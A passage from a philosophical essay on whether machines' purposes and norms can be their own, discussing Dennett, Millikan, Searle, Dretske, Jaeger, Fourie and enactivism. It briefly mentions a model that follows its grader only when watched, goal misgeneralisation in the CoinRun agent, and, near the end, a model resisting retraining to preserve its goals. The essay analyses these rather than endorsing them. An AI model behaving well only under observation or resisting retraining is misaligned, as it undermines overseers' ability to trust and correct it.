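3. Natural selection built human beings in a similar way. In the biologist Richard Dawkins's phrase, they are "survival machines" for their genes.
4. If the critics are right about the robot, people's purposes are likewise only derived from the selection of their genes.
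5. So either derived purposes can be real purposes, or people have none.

Dennett thinks people's purposes are real even though they derive from natural selection, and that a sophisticated robot's purposes could be real in the same way. He takes the same view of intentionality, the property of being about something, as thoughts, sentences and maps are. He says a shopping list in someone's head is no more intrinsically about groceries than a list on paper.

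In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed the third step as too radical. He points out that the biology behind it isn't controversial, but a critic can accept the biology and still reject the fourth step, because you had a purpose in mind when you built the robot and natural selection, as Dennett himself insists, had none. He admits that it looks embarrassing to derive real purposes from something that has purposes only figuratively. He answers that a chain of derived purposes has to start somewhere, and that a blind process that represents nothing is the right sort of place.

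### Two meanings of "derived"

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, argues that Dennett needs natural selection to explain more than it can. One doubt comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose a mutation gives one of two siblings a useful trait. The sibling without it dies young, and the other has a daughter who inherits it. Sober says the daughter has the trait because of the mutation and inheritance, and her uncle's death made no difference. If selection only removes individuals, it doesn't explain what the survivors are like. Neander replies that selection does help explain this when its effects accumulate over generations. Nanay doesn't try to settle the dispute, but notes that Dennett has to take the more controversial side.

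Even if selection partly explains people's purposes, it doesn't follow that they are derived. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. He thinks a purpose is derived only if the designer's work is enough to explain what the thing is supposed to do, as it is for a corkscrew. For a heart, one also has to explain what makes it the same type of thing as the ancestral hearts that selection favoured. Shape can't explain this, because fish and crocodiles have very different hearts and a malformed heart is still a heart. Descent can't either, because an eagle's wing descends from an amphibian's foreleg. The remaining option is function, but appealing to it would be circular, because selection was supposed to explain function.

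This last difficulty seems to threaten every selected-effects theory, but a selectionist can still object to Dennett's use of "derived". A heart's function is direct, in Millikan's sense, and does not depend on a maker's purposes. Unlike the robot, which gets its purpose from someone who already has one, people get theirs from natural selection, which has no purpose.

*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) makes a related point by contrasting thoughts with street signs, which derive their content from people's thoughts. Human development may give rise to some innate knowledge, but genes don't use that knowledge, so it doesn't represent anything for them. The paper also separates four claims that Dennett seems to conflate: that people lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that nothing has original intentionality.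 It argues that he establishes none of them for thoughts. The second and third are also hard to reconcile, because "only derived" means little if derived intentionality is no different from original intentionality.

Dennett's strict symmetry therefore looks doubtful, but we can still draw the weaker conclusion that a purpose can be real even though something outside its owner explains it. Critics of the robot then need a reason, beyond the difference in origin itself, why a purpose from a purposeful maker is less its owner's than one from a blind process.

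Nanay's test also implies, oddly, that a goal that training produces may be less derived than a corkscrew's function. The CoinRun agent's habit of running past the coin, for example, didn't come from its engineers' intentions. Nanay says that his argument doesn't show that computers can't think, and that comparing their intentionality with ours requires studying how they work.

### The vending machine in Panama

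Defenders of machine norms have reason to be careful about relying on Dennett, because he treats machines and people as equal partly by lowering the standard for people. His example is an American vending machine that accepts quarters. For some years Panama had a coin that such machines also accepted as a quarter. If a drinks company in Panama chooses the machine because it accepts that coin, the machine's function changes and an American quarter now counts as a fake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

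Dennett says the same could happen in principle to people's thoughts. He thinks that when two accounts of what something is for are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which is right. Millikan, who shares his respect for natural selection, disagrees. *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021) traces the disagreement to Dennett's view that people must interpret even natural design as if it had a mind behind it, which always leaves the interpreter some freedom.

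An intrinsic norm is supposed to hold regardless of what any observer thinks. If Dennett is right about interpretation, people may have fewer intrinsic norms than they suppose, and showing that a robot is in the same position as a person wouldn't show that the robot has any. To show that it does, a defender of machine norms needs something like Millikan's view, on which a thing's history fixes its function without an interpreter.

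### Searle's refusal

John Searle rejects the choice that Dennett offers and holds that some intentionality is intrinsic rather than derived. In his Chinese Room argument, a man in a room who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols. His answers satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, but he does not understand the symbols. They mean something only to the people who wrote the instructions and those who read the answers. Searle says that a computer running a program is in the same position, and that putting it inside a robot with a camera and motors only gives it more symbols to match.

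Searle also denies that evolution could give organisms purposes, because he thinks Darwin's achievement was to remove purpose from biology. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* quotes him as saying that functions "are never intrinsic but are always observer relative". This applies to hearts as well as screwdrivers, so he disagrees with selectionists about organs and not just with Dennett about minds. If an enactivist offered a bacterium's need for sugar as a norm, he would presumably reply that it too is observer relative.

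But Searle allows that an artefact could think. He says it obviously could if its makers duplicated whatever in the brain causes thought, and he treats whether some other chemistry would also work as an empirical question. His objection is that running a program isn't enough for thought, and it would apply equally to a computer that had formed by chance, without a maker.

### Dretske's argument and machines that learn

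Dretske (1993), in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, gave origins a larger role. According to Butlin, he ruled out artificial intelligence because he thought nothing artificial could be a product of learning. If an engineer builds the ability to find water into a robot, for example, that ability reflects what the engineer knew. The robot's inner states have only the functions that the engineer assigned, much as a builder gives a doorbell the function of signalling that someone has pressed the button.

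Some years earlier, Dretske had taken a more permissive view, telling Dennett that people could create an artefact that acquired original intentionality, though not one that had it at the moment of creation. A delivery robot that learns from rewards seems to qualify. If it learns to slow down on wet cobbles, which none of its engineers had thought about, that ability isn't theirs, even though they built the robot and chose the rewards. If so, the 1993 argument applies only to machines whose abilities are built in from the start, and it excludes artificial intelligence largely because of how it uses the word "artificial".

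Copying causes more trouble. Suppose the factory loads the trained robot's weights into 500 new robots, which then drive exactly as well as the first without having learned anything. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) suggests a way to handle such cases. It distinguishes between a system acquiring an inner state and that state coming to represent something, so makers could install states "destined" to represent particular things. The copied state for wet cobbles might begin to represent them once the new robot uses it to drive on the street.

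Dennett objects that a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. If trial and error during one lifetime can give a state a function that nobody assigned, then trial and error over many generations should be able to as well. Dretske accepted that, on his view, nothing innate is a belief or a reason. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, complained that Dretske also needed a moment when practice ends and mistakes become possible, and asked whether anyone marks that moment. For many trained systems, engineers more or less do, because they fix the weights on a particular day. This makes the line between practice and performance sharp, but it doesn't show that the line matters.

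A delivery robot could learn to deal with cobbles that its engineers didn't know about, and that learning could make the skill its own. But the engineers decided that fast, safe deliveries would earn points, so whether the standard is also the robot's own remains open.

### Goals that nobody gave the organism

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) contrasts algorithms with organisms. An organism makes and maintains its own parts, and its primary goal, which nobody gave it, is to keep doing so. People supply an algorithm's instructions, objectives, data and computing environment. Jaeger allows that an algorithm can choose among tasks without human help, but says that it always acts on somebody's behalf or doesn't act at all. On his account, even a language model has one fixed task, which is to find patterns in text and use them to complete phrases.

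A bacterium didn't choose its primary goal either, and it can't exchange that goal for another. If a fixed primary goal ruled out real autonomy, organisms would lack it too. Jaeger also says that natural selection often produces the behaviour by which organisms pursue their goals. "Setting its own goals" must therefore mean that an organism's goals come from the way it makes itself. This is the enactivist argument again, and the outside origin of an algorithm's goals adds little to it. Jaeger predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory, but then it would have makers too.

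Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, states the contrast in Aristotle's terms. An oak grows and nourishes itself because of its own nature, whereas a bed gets its purpose from the people who make and use it, and someone else has to repair it if it breaks. Fourie says that people impose and maintain an AI system's ends through design, training and deployment. He applies this even to goals that nobody wrote down, such as acquiring resources for an assigned task, so on this view the plans that Dennett's robot devises are still indirectly yours.

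Enactivists can accept that evolution shaped organisms and still deny that their norms depend on it. A mule is almost always sterile, so eating does nothing to pass on its genes, but it still needs food because its body would break down without it. Suppose you die in your capsule in 2100 and the robot goes on guarding you for three more centuries. By your standard, its work has become pointless. An enactivist will say that no other standard applies unless the robot also rebuilds the parts it uses. On this view, if it did that and each part depended on the others, its search for fuel would matter to it whether or not you were alive, and your having designed it would no longer be a reason to deny that the norm was its own.

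### What it takes to take over a norm

Many human norms begin as someone else's rule, unlike a mule's need for food. Suppose a girl's parents teach her to return what she borrows. At six, she does it when her father reminds her. At sixteen, she finds a neighbour's drill in the shed and takes it back without being asked. The rule came from her parents, but by sixteen it seems to be her own.

Barandiaran and colleagues allow that a norm from outside can become the individual's own, provided that she internalises it and failing to meet it affects her. This leaves open what internalising involves. By sixteen, the girl notices when she has broken the rule, she can revise it, it fits with other things she cares about, and she loses something by breaking it. Any of these might make the rule hers. The courier company's language model, which its developers trained to withhold customers' addresses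 and could retrain to hand them out, helps show how much each requires.

The model might meet the first condition fairly easily, by drafting a reply, finding an address in it and taking the address out. But a thermostat also corrects errors, so error correction can't be enough. What the model responds to also matters. The girl now responds to the drill, whereas at six she responded to her father. A model that withholds addresses only when it expects someone to check is still at the earlier stage, as the late version of o3 seemed to be when it followed its grader. Developers can test for this difference by varying whether the model believes anyone will check, but passing would show only that the model tracks the right thing.

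Revision is harder to assess because it covers both applying a rule intelligently and giving it up. The girl may decide that she needn't return a pencil stub, or that she shouldn't return a knife to someone who is threatening to use it. A model may be able to make and explain similar exceptions, and it might even argue persuasively that its rule about addresses is too strict. But the conversation doesn't change its weights, so only the developers can turn the argument into a lasting change, whereas the girl can persuade herself and act differently next week.

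Developers could remove this difference by letting the model retrain itself on its own conclusions, but it would still judge the address rule by other standards that came from its training. The girl likewise judges her parents' rule by ideas of fairness that she learned partly from them, and nobody, human or machine, can revise a norm without relying on other norms. If enactivists are right, a norm can also be intrinsic even when the agent can't revise it, as with a kitten's need for warmth. The ability to revise seems more important for norms that agents take from others, because it separates accepting a rule from merely having received it.

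A more demanding test is whether the norm is integrated with the agent's other norms. For the girl, returning things is tied to keeping promises and to being someone her friends can rely on. If she lost the habit, some of the rest would change or come into conflict. If developers retrained the model to give out addresses, and it still protected passwords and medical details exactly as before, with no inconsistency in what it said about privacy, that would suggest the rule about addresses was more like a separate setting. If the retraining also made the model careless with passwords, or left it giving reasons that its behaviour contradicted, the rule was connected to the rest of what it does and says about privacy. Integration is a matter of degree, and researchers could measure it.

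Different people may also have imposed the norms that need integrating. Fourie points out that an AI system has several levels, such as the trained model and the service that a company builds on it, and that the ends at these levels can conflict. If developers train a model to protect privacy and the courier company prompts it to confirm addresses, some process has to settle the conflict. If the company's engineers settle it by adding a priority rule, they have done the integrating. There is a stronger case that the model has done it if the model's own dispositions settle conflicts consistently, including conflicts that nobody planned for. Even then, the purposes it has integrated might still be other people's.

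Present models most clearly fail the last condition, that failure must leave the agent worse off, since a model is no worse off after leaking an address. A penalty during training changes the model's weights, but that change doesn't make the model worse off unless something was already at stake for it.

It is less clear that a norm is an agent's own because breaking it harms the agent. Suppose a woman promised a dying friend never to read his diaries. If she reads them, nobody will find out, and the only harm to her is her guilt. But she feels guilty because she already accepts the promise as binding, so the guilt can't be what made it binding on her. An enactivist can reply that the breach also weakens the commitments that make up her way of life. This is plausible for some breaches, and it explains why her guilt matters in a way that a number in a log file doesn't. Yet it seems that someone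 could break a promise once, in secret, without weakening much else, and still have done wrong by their own standard.

### Norms that somebody else can rewrite

Even if the model met all these conditions, its developers could still change the norm by retraining it. Having that power doesn't settle whose norm it is. If someone invented a pill that removed a person's honesty overnight, honest people would be in danger of losing their honesty, but it would still be their own while they had it.

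Who keeps the norm in place seems more relevant. A rule in the system prompt lasts only while the company leaves it there. A trained disposition would remain if the developers stopped intervening, but nothing the model does would help to maintain it. The girl's honesty lasts partly because she keeps acting on it and thinking about it. A norm that the model helped to sustain through its own activity would be more like hers, even if outsiders could still erase it.

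If a model resisted retraining, that would show that it was pursuing a goal, but not whether it had made the goal its own. Someone who values honesty would refuse the pill, and she would judge the offer by the honesty it threatens. A model's resistance might seem to show the same attachment, but almost any goal gives a system a reason to protect that goal from change, just as it gives the system a reason to stay switched on. Fourie lists preserving one's goals among the instrumental goals that researchers expect of capable systems, and he explains it by the end imposed on the system. Developers could also train a model to protest, or never to protest.
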